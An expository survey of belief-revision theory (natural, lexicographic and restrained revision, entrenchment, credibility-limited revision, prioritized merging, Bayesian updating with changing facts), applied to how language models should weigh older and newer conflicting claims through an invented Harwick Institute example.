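| *p* | *p* only and both, tied; neither; *q* only | *p* only and both, tied; neither; *q* only |
| *q* | both; *p* only; neither; *q* only | both; *q* only; *p* only; neither |
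| Not both | ***p* only**; both; neither; *q* only | ***q* only**; *p* only; neither; both |

The rules begin to order the worlds differently at the second message. Under natural revision, only the best world with a laboratory, "both", moves to the front. "Library only" is still ahead of "laboratory only", so when the agent hears about the money, it keeps its belief in the library and drops the laboratory. Under lexicographic revision, every world with a laboratory moves ahead of every world without one, so the agent keeps its belief in the laboratory. One agent ends up with the older claim and the other with the newer, although both accepted each message when it arrived and both rules satisfy all four of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates.

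So the success postulate alone doesn't establish that newer claims should beat older ones. That requires a stronger principle, which Booth and Meyer summarise as "more recent is better". Under this principle, an agent must accept its current input and also rank all its past inputs by recency.

Restrained revision gives the same answer as natural revision in the previous example, but Booth and Meyer designed it to avoid a fault that Darwiche and Pearl had found. Suppose someone sees a strange animal and takes it for a bird. When it comes closer, they see that it is red. An expert then tells them that it isn't a bird. They should still believe that it is red, but under natural revision they lose this belief. Seeing red made a red bird the most plausible possibility but left red and non-red animals of other kinds tied, so once the expert rules out a bird, the two are equally plausible. Rott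 complained that natural revision treats the second-to-last input with "utter disrespect". Restrained revision keeps the belief by breaking the tie in favour of red, and lexicographic revision keeps it too.

Booth and Meyer also have a counterexample to lexicographic revision. A visitor to a wildlife park clearly sees a red creature in the distance. A local says that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature then comes closer and is plainly not a bird. The sensible conclusion is that the local was wrong, but lexicographic revision keeps the local's remark because it is more recent than the first sighting, so the visitor has to conclude that the creature isn't red.

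Lexicographic revision can make an even worse mistake about who heads the Harwick Institute. Suppose an agent believes that exactly one of Okafor and Lind is the head, and finds "both" and "neither" equally implausible. It then hears "Okafor is the head" followed by "Lind is the head". These messages conflict only because the agent believes there is a single head. That belief is older than either message, so under lexicographic revision the agent gives it up and concludes that the institute has two heads. Under natural or restrained revision, it concludes that only Lind is the head.

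Darwiche and Pearl thought it was right to accept both answers in a case with the same structure. In their example, a detective believes that either John or Mary committed a murder alone. After finding persuasive evidence against John and then against Mary, the detective should conclude that both were involved. The claims about the institute follow the same pattern, but we are far more confident that it has one head than a detective is that a murder had one culprit. A supporter of lexicographic revision could exempt the belief in a single head from revision, but they would then be conceding that some earlier beliefs deserve protection from later ones.

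These disagreements have lasted for decades. Booth and Chandler, in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, suggest that the choice among such rules rests on a mistake, because a ranking of worlds doesn't contain enough information to settle what an agent should do next. They imagine someone who thinks that neither Pam nor Sam will go to a party, then learns that Pam is going, and later that Sam is going. If Pam and Sam are strangers, the news about Sam is no reason to doubt the news about Pam. If they dislike each other, it may be reasonable to conclude that Pam has changed her plans. Yet the person's initial ranking of the four combinations can be identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the ranking must give the same answer in both, whether it favours older or newer inputs. The cases differ in whether one piece of news counts as evidence against the other, so the agent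 needs a record of how its beliefs bear on one another.

### The objection to the second postulate

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate. When a later input contradicts an earlier one, this postulate requires the same final beliefs as if only the later input had arrived. Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, describe how much information this can discard. Someone who knows nothing about a party hears from a reliable source that Alice and Bob both went, then learns that Alice did not go. The second message contradicts the first, so the postulate requires them to stop believing that Bob went, even though it seems obvious that they may go on believing it.

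The loss grows with the size of the first message. If an agent with no beliefs about the world learns a huge list of facts as a single statement, and then learns that one of them is false, the second postulate makes it lose all the rest. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez had made the same complaint in 2000, using the example of an electric circuit. Someone who learns that the circuit's adder and multiplier both work, and then that the adder does not, has no reason to forget that the multiplier works.

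Repetition doesn't help the earlier claim either. The postulate applies to every epistemic state, including that of an agent that has heard "Lind is the head" ninety-nine times. If this agent hears it once more and then hears "Lind is not the head", the postulate cancels the hundredth message. The same reasoning cancels the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. The agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had never heard the claim before the denial. This may be reasonable if all hundred messages copied one mistake, but not if they came from a hundred independent witnesses.

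Delgrande and Jin think the case against the postulate is less clear than these examples suggest. If one informant vouched for both the adder and the multiplier, and the adder turns out to be broken, the informant may have been careless about both, so it could be sensible to give up everything the informant said. They also point out that the corresponding condition on the ranking looks harmless, because learning *p* gives an agent no obvious reason to reorder the worlds in which *p* is false.

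Delgrande and Jin trace the problem to AGM having no way to express how many pieces of information an agent has received. "Alice and Bob went" can be a single report or two separate reports that arrived together, and AGM represents both as one sentence. Delgrande and Jin therefore let an agent revise by a set of sentences. If the set contains "Alice went" and "Bob went" as separate items, and the agent is later told that Alice didn't go, it still believes that Bob went, provided that nothing else connects the two. If the set contains only the combined sentence, the agent may still lose both beliefs.

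This remedy limits the damage to other beliefs, but the learner still gives up the contradicted one. It would matter for a model fine-tuned on a batch of texts that names Lind as the institute's head and also gives its address and budget. If a later text denies only that Lind is the head, the model should probably keep the address when the batch was out of date on that one point, but not when somebody made up the whole batch. To apply this distinction, a learner would have to know which claims arrived together and whether they depended on the same source.

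### Which rules lead to the truth

AGM and its successors are mainly concerned with consistency, but a consistent agent can still be wrong. Learning theory asks which rules eventually lead an agent to the truth. In the standard set-up, one of several possible worlds is the actual one, and the agent receives an endless stream of true observations. Every observation that is true of the actual world appears at least once. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) defines success as "identification in the limit", which means that the agent eventually settles on the actual world and never changes its mind again.

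A revision rule is universal if it can solve every problem of this kind that any method can solve, given a suitable initial ranking of the worlds. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023) states a theorem, proved by Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets, that lexicographic revision and conditioning are universal but minimal revision, another name for natural revision, is not. Conditioning here means deleting every world that an observation rules out.

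The strange animal shows how natural revision can fail. Suppose it is red and not a bird. The observer sees its colour once, and from then on sees only that it isn't a bird. This stream satisfies the conditions, because each true observation appears at least once. But the observer loses the belief about colour after the second observation, and nothing later restores it. An observer who initially ranked all four worlds equally would get the right answer, but the theorem implies that for some learnable problems, no initial ranking helps.

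*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) places this theorem among related results. Kelly had shown that strict forms of minimal change can greatly restrict what an agent can learn, a problem he called "inductive amnesia". Baltag and Smets found that repeated lexicographic revisions converge when the inputs are true and the number of worlds is finite, while repeated natural revisions may not. But Baccini and colleagues show that natural revision is universal for some important classes of problem, including problems with finitely many possibilities in which the agent could also observe the opposite of anything it could observe.

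Lexicographic revision succeeds in these results because it retains earlier inputs that natural revision can lose. Its preference for later inputs plays no part, because a stream of true observations about an unchanging world never contains two inputs that contradict each other. On such a stream, lexicographic revision leads the agent to the most plausible worlds that fit all the inputs, and the order of the inputs doesn't change which worlds these are. The results therefore don't support the rule that gives most weight to recency.

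Recency starts to matter when some inputs are false. If a true denial follows each false claim, a lexicographic agent accepts the denial and recovers. An agent that uses conditioning can't recover, because the false claim made it delete the actual world. This resembles the case where the web pages about Okafor were mistaken and the later texts correct them. But if the later texts about Lind are lies, a lexicographic agent replaces a true belief with a false one and keeps it unless somebody corrects it. Prioritized merging, which ranks claims by reliability, would avoid this if the agent knew which texts to trust.

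### Training as lexicographic revision

Aravanis also connects lexicographic revision to the training of neural networks. He studies binary networks, in which every input and output is 0 or 1. He treats each combination of inputs as a possible world, and the network's "belief set" represents the combinations for which its output is 1. A training step that changes the outputs therefore changes the belief set.

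His theorem describes each step as a lexicographic revision followed by a contraction. When the old and new sets of combinations overlap, the revision removes those for which the output is no longer 1, and the contraction adds those for which it has become 1. When the sets do not overlap, the revision alone replaces the old set with the new one. The same two operations apply throughout training, and both meet Darwiche and Pearl's standards for repeated change.

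Aravanis illustrates the idea with two small networks. One has three inputs and learns to output 1 when at least two of them are 1. Its accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent over four recorded stages. The other learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 30 images of 10 by 10 black or white pixels. It ends up classifying 29 of them correctly.

The theorem shows only that suitable revisions exist. Aravanis constructs the sentence for each revision by comparing the network before and after the step, so the sentence describes the outcome, not a training example the network received. His earlier work showed that amnesic revision, together with a matching contraction, can also describe any single step. Amnesic and lexicographic revision differ greatly in how much an agent remembers, so we can't tell from their both fitting whether training gives priority to the latest claim.

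The theorem also requires that the network's output for each combination of inputs change at most once during training. Aravanis found that both of his examples met this condition, though he trained the second network on only 30 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible images that its 100 pixels allow. He presents the condition as one that often holds in practice but is not guaranteed.

The condition fails if a network starts by outputting 0 for some input, learns to output 1, and then learns in a later stage to output 0 again. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that learns that Okafor is the head, switches to Lind after fine-tuning, and back to Okafor after another round.

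## The view that earlier beliefs deserve protection

Suppose a model has learned that the Harwick Institute is in Bergen from several hundred unrelated web pages, including a planning application, a train timetable and a former cook's memoir. During fine-tuning, it is trained on a single text that puts the institute in Oslo. If the model always adopted the latest claim, that one text would outweigh all the earlier ones. People who think that earlier beliefs deserve protection find this absurd, because an error in one text is much more likely than the same error in several hundred. They also want to protect beliefs that many others depend on. A mistaken change to such a belief spreads to everything the model has concluded from it, so the model should need more than one contrary statement to change it.

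### Entrenchment and the web of belief

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, imagines a database with four claims: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one of the four claims must be given up, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors proposes giving up the least entrenched. Entrenchment is how strongly a belief resists removal when beliefs conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it depends on how much a belief explains and how useful it is in inquiry, so an agent should generally keep a law of nature and give up a single observation.

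Gärdenfors treats entrenchment as a ranking that obeys a few rules. If *p* implies *q*, then *q* is at least as entrenched as *p*, because nobody can consistently drop *q* and keep *p*. "*p* and *q*" is exactly as entrenched as the weaker of the two. Only logical truths have the highest rank, so every factual belief can in principle fall. When an agent removes *p*, the ranking determines what else it keeps:

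*q survives the removal of p if and only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p*

The agent needs "*p* or *q*" to infer *q* after learning that *p* is false. If its belief about the institute's location is more entrenched than its belief about who heads the institute, it always keeps the belief about the location when it learns that the head has changed.

In a less formal account from 1970, the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian compared beliefs to a web in which those at the core are harder to overturn than those at the edge, although any of them may eventually be overturned. Hase and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of overturning a core belief with the claim that the moon is made of cheese. Anyone who accepted it would have to decide whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock, and then rethink the history of the solar system.

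Entrenchment gives older beliefs only limited protection in AGM. The ranking determines which of them the agent gives up to make room for a new claim, but the success postulate requires the agent to accept the claim. An agent that hears about the cheese can only choose how to adjust its other beliefs to fit. To protect a belief from the new claim itself, the agent needs a rule that allows it to reject the claim.

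### Rules that can refuse a claim

Theorists call such rules non-prioritized revision. *A semantic approach to non-prioritized belief revision* (2021) justifies them on the grounds that a realistic agent should not always blindly believe what people tell it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several versions. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a conflicting claim only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. In David Makinson's screened revision, the agent rejects anything inconsistent with a set of core beliefs. In selective revision, the agent can accept part of a message and ignore the rest.

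Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility limited revision*, set out five ways to construct a more general rule. The agent has a set *C* of claims that it finds credible enough to accept:

*if p is in C, revise K by p as usual; otherwise leave K as it is*

*C* might contain every claim above some threshold of plausibility, for example. The rule leaves open where the threshold should lie.

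An agent that refuses a claim should still remember it. In an example from *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision* (Booth 2005), a six-year-old comes home and claims to have had lunch at school with King Gustav. The parent doesn't believe it, but the story seems less incredible after the television news reports that the king made a surprise visit to a local school. But Booth proves that if an agent's core beliefs are fixed and it follows a suitably adapted version of Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate, a claim rejected for contradicting the core has no effect on how the agent responds to later ordinary inputs, however many times the claim is repeated, "be it one or one billion". Booth finds this reasonable when one source keeps repeating itself. For other cases he studies a second operation, which changes the core. He constructs both operations from a record of what the agent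 has heard.

An explanation can also make a claim acceptable. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) describes agents that may reject a claim on its own but accept it together with more information. An agent could refuse "Lind heads the institute" and accept "Okafor has retired and Lind heads the institute", even though the second claim implies the first and so can't be more probable. The retirement explains why so many older pages name Okafor, so the agent can accept the longer message without concluding that all those pages were wrong.

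### Acceptance by repetition

In *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence*, Delgrande uses probabilities to work out when an agent should accept a claim. The agent gives each possible world a probability and receives reports from a source with a known reliability *q*, strictly between 0.5 and 1. After a report that *p* is true, the agent multiplies the probability of every world where *p* is true by *q* and that of every other world by 1 − *q*, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

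Delgrande determines what the agent believes outright by taking the most probable worlds, one after another, until their total probability reaches a chosen confidence level. (Equally probable worlds go in together.) The agent believes whatever is true in all of them. The simpler rule of believing every claim whose own probability is high enough leads to a well-known paradox. In a large lottery, the agent would believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win.

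Under Delgrande's rule, the agent need not accept a claim after one report, but will accept it after enough reports if its initial probability is above zero. Suppose either Okafor or Lind heads the institute, and the agent's credence that Okafor does is 0.99. Independent reports arrive from sources that name the right person 80 per cent of the time. Each report naming Lind multiplies the odds on Lind by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

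| Reports naming Lind | Credence in Okafor | Credence in Lind | Belief at a confidence level of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Okafor |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | Okafor |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | undecided |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.39 | undecided |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.72 | undecided |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.91 | Lind |

A source that is usually right has so little effect at first because Lind was very unlikely to be the head. In 10,000 cases like this one, Lind would be the head in 100, and the source would correctly name him in 80 of those. Okafor would be the head in the other 9,900, and the source would wrongly name Lind in 1,980 of those. So when the source names Lind, it is right in only 80 of 2,060 cases, or about 4 per cent.

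The calculation depends on the reports being independent. If the last four are copies of the first, the credence in Okafor should stay at 0.96. Delgrande also assumes that the world doesn't change, so the table would be wrong if Lind might have taken over since the agent formed its belief.

If the agent began with a credence of one in a million in Lind, ten independent reports would raise it to just over a half, but if it began at zero, no number of reports would change it. The belief in Okafor would then be as immune to revision as one of Makinson's core beliefs. An agent that might be wrong about its core should therefore avoid giving any possible claim a probability of zero.

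Delgrande also shows that when a report is almost certain to be right, so that its reliability outweighs every difference between the agent's existing probabilities, the rule becomes lexicographic revision, and the new claim always wins. For every report in a sequence to win this way, each would have to be reliable enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. Developers can rarely assume this about successive batches of training data.

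### Corrections and attacks in training

Hase and colleagues want models to be easy to correct but hard to mislead. They would want a model to accept a claim that everyone trusted, however badly it conflicted with what the model already believed. But they also want models to resist some changes, such as fine-tuning that removes safety training, and false claims that users make in conversation. Resistance here means making harmful changes difficult, or having the model express doubt about false text it has produced, rather than making the weights impossible to alter. They complain that tests of editing methods don't distinguish changes a model should accept from those it should refuse.

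A bare training example doesn't name its source, so the model can't use it to tell a legitimate correction from a fraud. The institute's board might ask for a correction that names Lind, or a fraudster with access to the training data might add the identical example. A gradient step depends on the current weights, the text and the training settings. These are the same in both cases, so the weights change in the same way. If the belief in Okafor is so entrenched that the fraud fails, the correction fails too. If the developer trains long enough for the correction to succeed, the same amount of training would also let the fraud succeed.

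A longer text could name the board as its source, but a fraudster can copy those words. The developer is better placed than the model to detect the fraud, because they may know who supplied each batch and can reject a suspicious one before training. Models may still have some ability to judge sources. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that during fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from data that has been more useful for predicting later data. But they also cite evidence that models often rely on poor signs of trustworthiness when answering questions from retrieved documents, so a developer can't leave judging sources to the model.

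### Damage to unrelated beliefs

Another reason to protect what a model has learned is practical: replacing one belief may damage others. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues tested this in *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025), mainly on GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model. They first trained it on 2,000 simple facts, such as an actress's mother tongue. In one condition, they then trained it on another 1,000 facts that contradicted none of them, and the model still answered about 93 per cent of the original 2,000 correctly.

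In the other condition, they trained the model on the 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 more, and then on 1,000 claims that contradicted the second batch. These contradictions were unrelated to the original 2,000 facts, but accuracy on those facts fell to 18 per cent. Clemente and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has six billion weights.

They also tried to limit the damage by changing only some of the network's neurons, and tested two knowledge-editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. The first figure in each cell below is accuracy on the unrelated facts, and the second is the share of contradictions the model learned.

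| Method | 10 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% / 100% | 18% / 99% |
| Changing the 8,000 neurons most relevant to the new claims | 60% / 99% | 20% / 100% |
| Changing the 8,000 neurons least used in earlier training | 91% / 2% | 22% / 28% |
| ROME | 89% / 24% | 15% / 16% |
| MEMIT | 96% / 0% | 61% / 20% |

The methods that preserved most of the unrelated facts taught the model few or none of the contradictions. Changing the most relevant neurons gave the best compromise for ten contradictions, but the model still lost about two fifths of the unrelated facts.

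It isn't clear how much of this damage comes from contradiction itself. With ordinary fine-tuning, ten contradictions did slightly more harm than a thousand, which would be odd if each contradiction added to the damage. Training repeatedly on a tiny set of examples may account for much of the loss, and Clemente and colleagues did not test ten new facts that contradicted nothing. They did test 1,000 such facts, which makes that comparison better, but the model needed twice as many passes through the data to learn the contradictions as to learn the new facts. Extra training can't be the whole explanation, because the loss also appeared with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, when both conditions used the same settings.

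The results may not carry over to current models, which are far larger. The model had learned the 2,000 "old" facts by fine-tuning shortly before, so the experiment doesn't show how well knowledge from pretraining would survive. Clemente and colleagues also did not mix any of the old facts into the later training, which some methods do to prevent forgetting.

Even if the damage is general, it doesn't show that the older claim is true. If Lind really is the head, the developer still wants the model to name him and has to find a safer way to teach it. Clemente and colleagues found that simple classifiers, using measurements taken inside the network, could tell whether a fact was new to the model, already known or contradictory. They were right about 95 per cent of the time for a pretrained model and over 99 per cent for a fine-tuned one. A developer could use one to find contradictions before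 training on them. Clemente and colleagues suggest that models should then keep both claims with their context, as people did when astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet. They did not test this remedy, and it would suit a change of head at the institute better than an error about who had been in charge.

### Whether arriving first is a reason

The strongest objection to this view is that a model learning a belief first is not evidence that the belief is true. If the developer had trained the model on the texts about Lind first and the pages about Okafor second, a rule protecting earlier beliefs would have favoured Lind, even though the facts about the institute would have been the same.

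One reply appeals to what Gärdenfors calls informational economy. Information is valuable, so an agent should lose as little of it as possible when it changes its mind. This is a good reason not to forget the institute's address when its head changes, but it doesn't favour Okafor over Lind. Each claim names one person as head, so the agent loses the same amount of information whichever it rejects.

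A second reply comes from the coherence theory of belief, which Gärdenfors contrasts with the foundations theory. On the foundations theory, an agent keeps track of the reasons for its beliefs and drops any belief that has lost them. On the coherence theory, an agent can ignore where its beliefs came from, as long as they fit together, and should change them as little as it can. This suits a language model, which has no separate list of its sources. But suppose someone believes that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter only because they read it in a book, and a knowledgeable friend tells them the book was a novel. They should give up both beliefs, however long they have held them and however well they fit with everything else.

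The ranking also needs a justification. John Pollock, in a paper also called *Belief Revision*, points out that an entrenchment ordering might reflect only personal preferences. Protecting a belief because many others depend on it has the same problem. If a model has inferred from Okafor's position that she signs the institute's contracts and chairs its meetings, those conclusions make the belief about her position harder to give up, but they don't make it more likely to be true. They would support it only if the model had independent evidence for them, such as a contract with Okafor's signature. Laws of nature deserve their high rank because people have checked so many of their consequences.

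Delgrande's rule avoids the objection because it protects a belief only as much as the belief's probability justifies. Since the rule multiplies the odds, the same evidence leads to the same credence regardless of the order in which it arrives.

Protecting what a model learned in pretraining may still be a useful rule of thumb. Pretraining data is far larger and more varied than most fine-tuning data, so an earlier claim will often have more independent sources behind it. The rule fails when a claim's sources all copied the same mistake.

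## The view that order matters only as a sign of date and reliability

*Iterated revision as prioritized merging* (Delgrande, Dubois and Lang, 2006) argues against the assumption that newer information should override older information. In its example, someone comes home to three messages on an answering machine, each from a friend reporting independently on the same party. The machine plays the messages in the order they were left, but it would be odd to trust the third friend most for having rung last. If the facts don't change while the reports come in, they could have arrived in any other order, so their order is no reason to trust one over another. Sometimes the older report is better. A historian, for example, may give more weight to an early account of an ancient event because its author was closer to it.

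On this view, a model shouldn't prefer Lind to Okafor merely because it learned about Lind later. It should choose based on when each claim was true and how reliable its source is. Training order can be a clue to both, since developers often use the later stages for newer or more carefully checked material. But a model that has the date doesn't need to infer it from training order.

Delgrande and colleagues think that theorists of belief change have confused three problems. A doctor examining a patient relies on general knowledge about diseases and treats the symptoms as certain. Each symptom may change the diagnosis but not the general knowledge. A detective questioning unreliable witnesses has to weigh their testimony against opinions that are also uncertain. And a doctor who learns that a disease has become more common has to change the general knowledge itself. The argument against recency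 applies to the detective's problem, where old opinions and new reports are both evidence about the same facts. The conflicting texts about the Harwick Institute are evidence of this kind.

### Prioritized merging

Delgrande and colleagues propose prioritized merging, which combines reports by reliability, regardless of the order in which they arrive. A report at a higher level of reliability takes precedence over any report at a lower level. The agent's existing opinions are also treated as reports with their own levels, so a new report can be rejected in favor of an old opinion. The success postulate forbids this, but Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern (1998) had already objected in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* that the postulate is often undesirable when observations are noisy.

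Suppose the institute's audited accounts, at the higher level, name Lind as its head. Three web pages at the lower level state that Okafor is the head, that the institute is in Bergen, and that it has a library. Best-out, a cautious version of merging, works down from the top and stops at the first level that would cause a contradiction, so an agent using it believes that Lind is the head but has no view about Bergen or the library. Two other versions, discrimin and leximin, keep whatever they can from the lower level, so the agent loses only the claim about Okafor.

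Discrimin and leximin can give different answers when reports at the same level conflict. If two pages name Okafor, a third equally reliable page names Lind, and no source is more reliable, leximin follows the majority and discrimin leaves the question open.

Ordinary repeated revision is a special case of this method, in which each report has its own level, higher than those of all earlier reports. Anyone who uses it assumes that each source is more reliable than all those before it. Delgrande and colleagues show that most of the usual postulates for repeated revision follow from their own postulates for merging. The exception among those they examine is Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate, which cancels an earlier message entirely when a later one contradicts it.

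A drawback of strict levels is that no number of reports at one level can outweigh a single report at the level above. Two independent sources that are each right 80 per cent of the time multiply the odds on a claim by 16 when they agree, while one source that is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies them by only 9. The two weaker sources should therefore outweigh the stronger one if they agree and it contradicts them. Delgrande and colleagues suggest softer priorities as a topic for further work.

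Delgrande's later proposal in *Revising by an Inconsistent Set of Formulas* has no levels and treats all the reports as one set, even if they contradict each other. The agent considers every largest consistent selection of reports and believes the one it already found most plausible. This makes the order irrelevant, but the agent's existing plausibility ranking has to reflect everything it knows about the sources.

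### What an agent knows about its sources

How sources are connected also matters. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued this in 2009 with an example that *When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn, 2013) examines in detail. Two fair coins lie in closed boxes. Alice reports that the first coin shows heads, and Bert reports that the second does. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, then contradict them. Carla reports that the first coin shows tails, and Dora reports that the second does. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports that the first coin shows heads.

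Elmer's report isn't about the second coin, so it seems natural to go on believing Dora. But if Carla's and Dora's reports count as a single input, Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate requires the agent to give up both when Elmer contradicts Carla. The agent then goes back to believing Bert, even though he is less reliable than Dora. Stalnaker concluded that theorists can say little of substance about repeated revision unless they represent what the agent knows about its sources.

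Pacuit and colleagues reply that the example doesn't specify in what sense the witnesses are independent. They build several probabilistic models of it. In one, the witnesses make mistakes independently. If the odds that a report is right are 10 to 1 for Alice and Bert, 100 to 1 for Carla and Dora, and 1,000 to 1 for Elmer, the probability that the first coin shows heads and the second tails is 0.90. In another model, Carla and Dora tend to be wrong together, so Elmer's report also discredits Dora. With comparable numbers, the probability that both coins show heads is 0.90. Stalnaker described the witnesses as independent, so he probably had the first answer in mind. But the same five reports in the same order support opposite beliefs about the second coin, depending on how the witnesses' mistakes are related.

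An agent may also have to find out which sources are reliable. In *Belief Reconfiguration*, Konieczny, Perrotin and Pino Pérez assume that the agent has an "oracle", a source that is never wrong, such as direct observation. The agent works out how often each source has contradicted the oracle and sorts all past messages from the least to the most reliable source, with the oracle's at the end. It then applies an ordinary revision rule to the messages in their new order.

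Their main example uses abstract letters, but it could describe three publications about the buildings of the Harwick Institute:

| New message | What the agent then believes |
|---|---|
| Guidebook: an archive, no canteen | Archive, no canteen |
| Newspaper: an archive and a canteen | Archive, canteen |
| Guidebook: a boathouse | Archive, canteen, boathouse |
| Blog: no archive, no canteen | No archive, no canteen, boathouse |
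| Observation: an archive | Archive, canteen, boathouse |
| Blog: an archive and a boathouse | Archive, canteen, boathouse |
| Newspaper: a canteen, no boathouse | Archive, canteen, no boathouse |
| Observation: no canteen | Archive, no canteen, boathouse |

The last observation shows that both of the newspaper's messages were partly wrong. The blog has been wrong in one of its two messages and the guidebook has never been wrong, so the guidebook's messages now take priority. The agent again believes that the boathouse exists, although the newspaper denied this more recently.

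Konieczny and colleagues still use recency to decide between sources with equally good records, because people learn new things and correct their mistakes. This is a reason to prefer the claim made later, which may not be the claim a model learned later.

They also note that a dishonest source could build a good record by sending many true but trivial messages before a lie. And developers rarely have an oracle. Konieczny and colleagues leave cases without an oracle to future work, but suggest that the agent could compare the sources with each other. However, sources that had copied the same mistake would then appear to confirm it.

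### Reports about a fact that may have changed

If the institute may have replaced its head between two reports, the reports' dates matter even when both sources are equally reliable. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) gives the exact rule for a fact with two possible values and a fixed chance, *h*, of changing between one report and the next.

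Suppose the head is either Okafor or Lind, and both are equally likely at first. An earlier report names Okafor, a later one names Lind, and each source is right 90 per cent of the time. After the earlier report, the credence in Okafor is 0.9. The agent then has to allow for a change since that report:

*credence that Okafor is head now = 0.9 × (1 − h) + 0.1 × h*

The first part covers the possibility that Okafor was the head and stayed, and the second that Lind was the head and Okafor replaced him. The later report then multiplies the odds on Lind by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

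| Chance that the head changed | Later source is right | Credence in Okafor before the later report | Credence in Lind after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.74 | 0.35 |

If the head can't have changed, the two reports cancel out. If heads stay for five years on average, the chance of a change over a year is roughly 20 per cent, which raises the credence in Lind to 0.76. The later report is favoured because the earlier one may have been true but gone out of date. But if the later source is right only 60 per cent of the time, the credence in Lind is about 0.35, so the older report is more likely to name the current head.

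The chance of change also limits how much old evidence can count. However many sources named Okafor in the past, the odds that she is still the head can't exceed (1 − *h*)/*h*, which is 4 to 1 when *h* is 20 per cent. A later report naming Lind, from a source that is right 90 per cent of the time, raises the credence in Lind to at least 0.69. More generally, the later report outweighs any amount of older evidence if its source is less likely to be wrong than the fact was to change.

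### Why dates make reading order irrelevant

The calculation above takes the reports in date order, but an agent that keeps track of who was head at each time can read dated reports in any order. The next table shows the four possibilities when the chance of change is 20 per cent and each source is right 90 per cent of the time.

| Head at the earlier date | Head now | Credence at first | Factor for the report "Okafor then" | Factor for the report "Lind now" | Credence after both |
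|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | Okafor | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Okafor | Lind | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Lind | Okafor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Lind | Lind | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.23 |

The agent multiplies each initial credence by the two factors and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It can apply the factors in either order, so its credence that Lind is the head now is 0.53 + 0.23, or 0.76, whichever report it reads first. The updates therefore commute, although the answer depends on the dates of the reports.

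Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* reaches a similar conclusion about theories that don't use probabilities. It shows that revision and update are both ways of conditioning on new information, and that they differ mainly in what the agent initially believes about change. Update, for example, explains surprising observations by assuming that changes happened as late as possible. When Friedman and Halpern replaced each claim *p* with claims of the form "*p* is true at time *m*", update came very close to meeting the requirements for revision.

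### The four histories of the Harwick Institute

The texts about Okafor and Lind could be the same in all four histories, so the agent can distinguish them only by what it knows about the sources and dates. These invented figures show how such knowledge would change the result:

| What happened | Earlier source is right | Later source is right | Chance that the head changed | Credence that Lind is head now | Credence that Okafor was head earlier |
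|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind succeeded Okafor | 90% | 90% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| The earlier claim was an error | 60% | 90% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| The later claim is a lie | 90% | 50% | 20% | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Two sources disagree | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the case of the error, the agent knows that the web pages all copied one careless directory, so it counts them as a single weak source. In the case of the lie, it knows that the later source is no more reliable than chance. The two halves of the divided board make claims about the same moment, so nothing could have changed between them.

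With these figures, the agent leans towards the right answer about both periods, or stays undecided where it should. It treats a succession differently from an error, which a rule of choosing the latest claim can't do. But the agent can do this only because someone has supplied the right figures.

### Using a prior instead of a fixed rule

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) makes a similar argument about conflicts between a model's memory and a text in its prompt. Existing methods settle these conflicts with a rule chosen in advance, such as always following the text. The paper argues that a system needs a prior, an estimate of how often the text is right in the setting where people use the system.

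Suppose that in each conflict either the text or the memory is right, but not both, and that an answer scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. If the text is right in 90 per cent of cases, following it scores 0.8 on average and following memory scores −0.8. If the text is right in only 30 per cent of cases, following it scores −0.4 and following memory scores 0.4. No fixed choice is best in both settings, but a system that knows the percentage can choose the better source in each. Pham Van and Tran prove a more general version of this result. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the prior gives the starting odds that the text, rather than the memory, is right, and evidence about the two sources then changes those odds.

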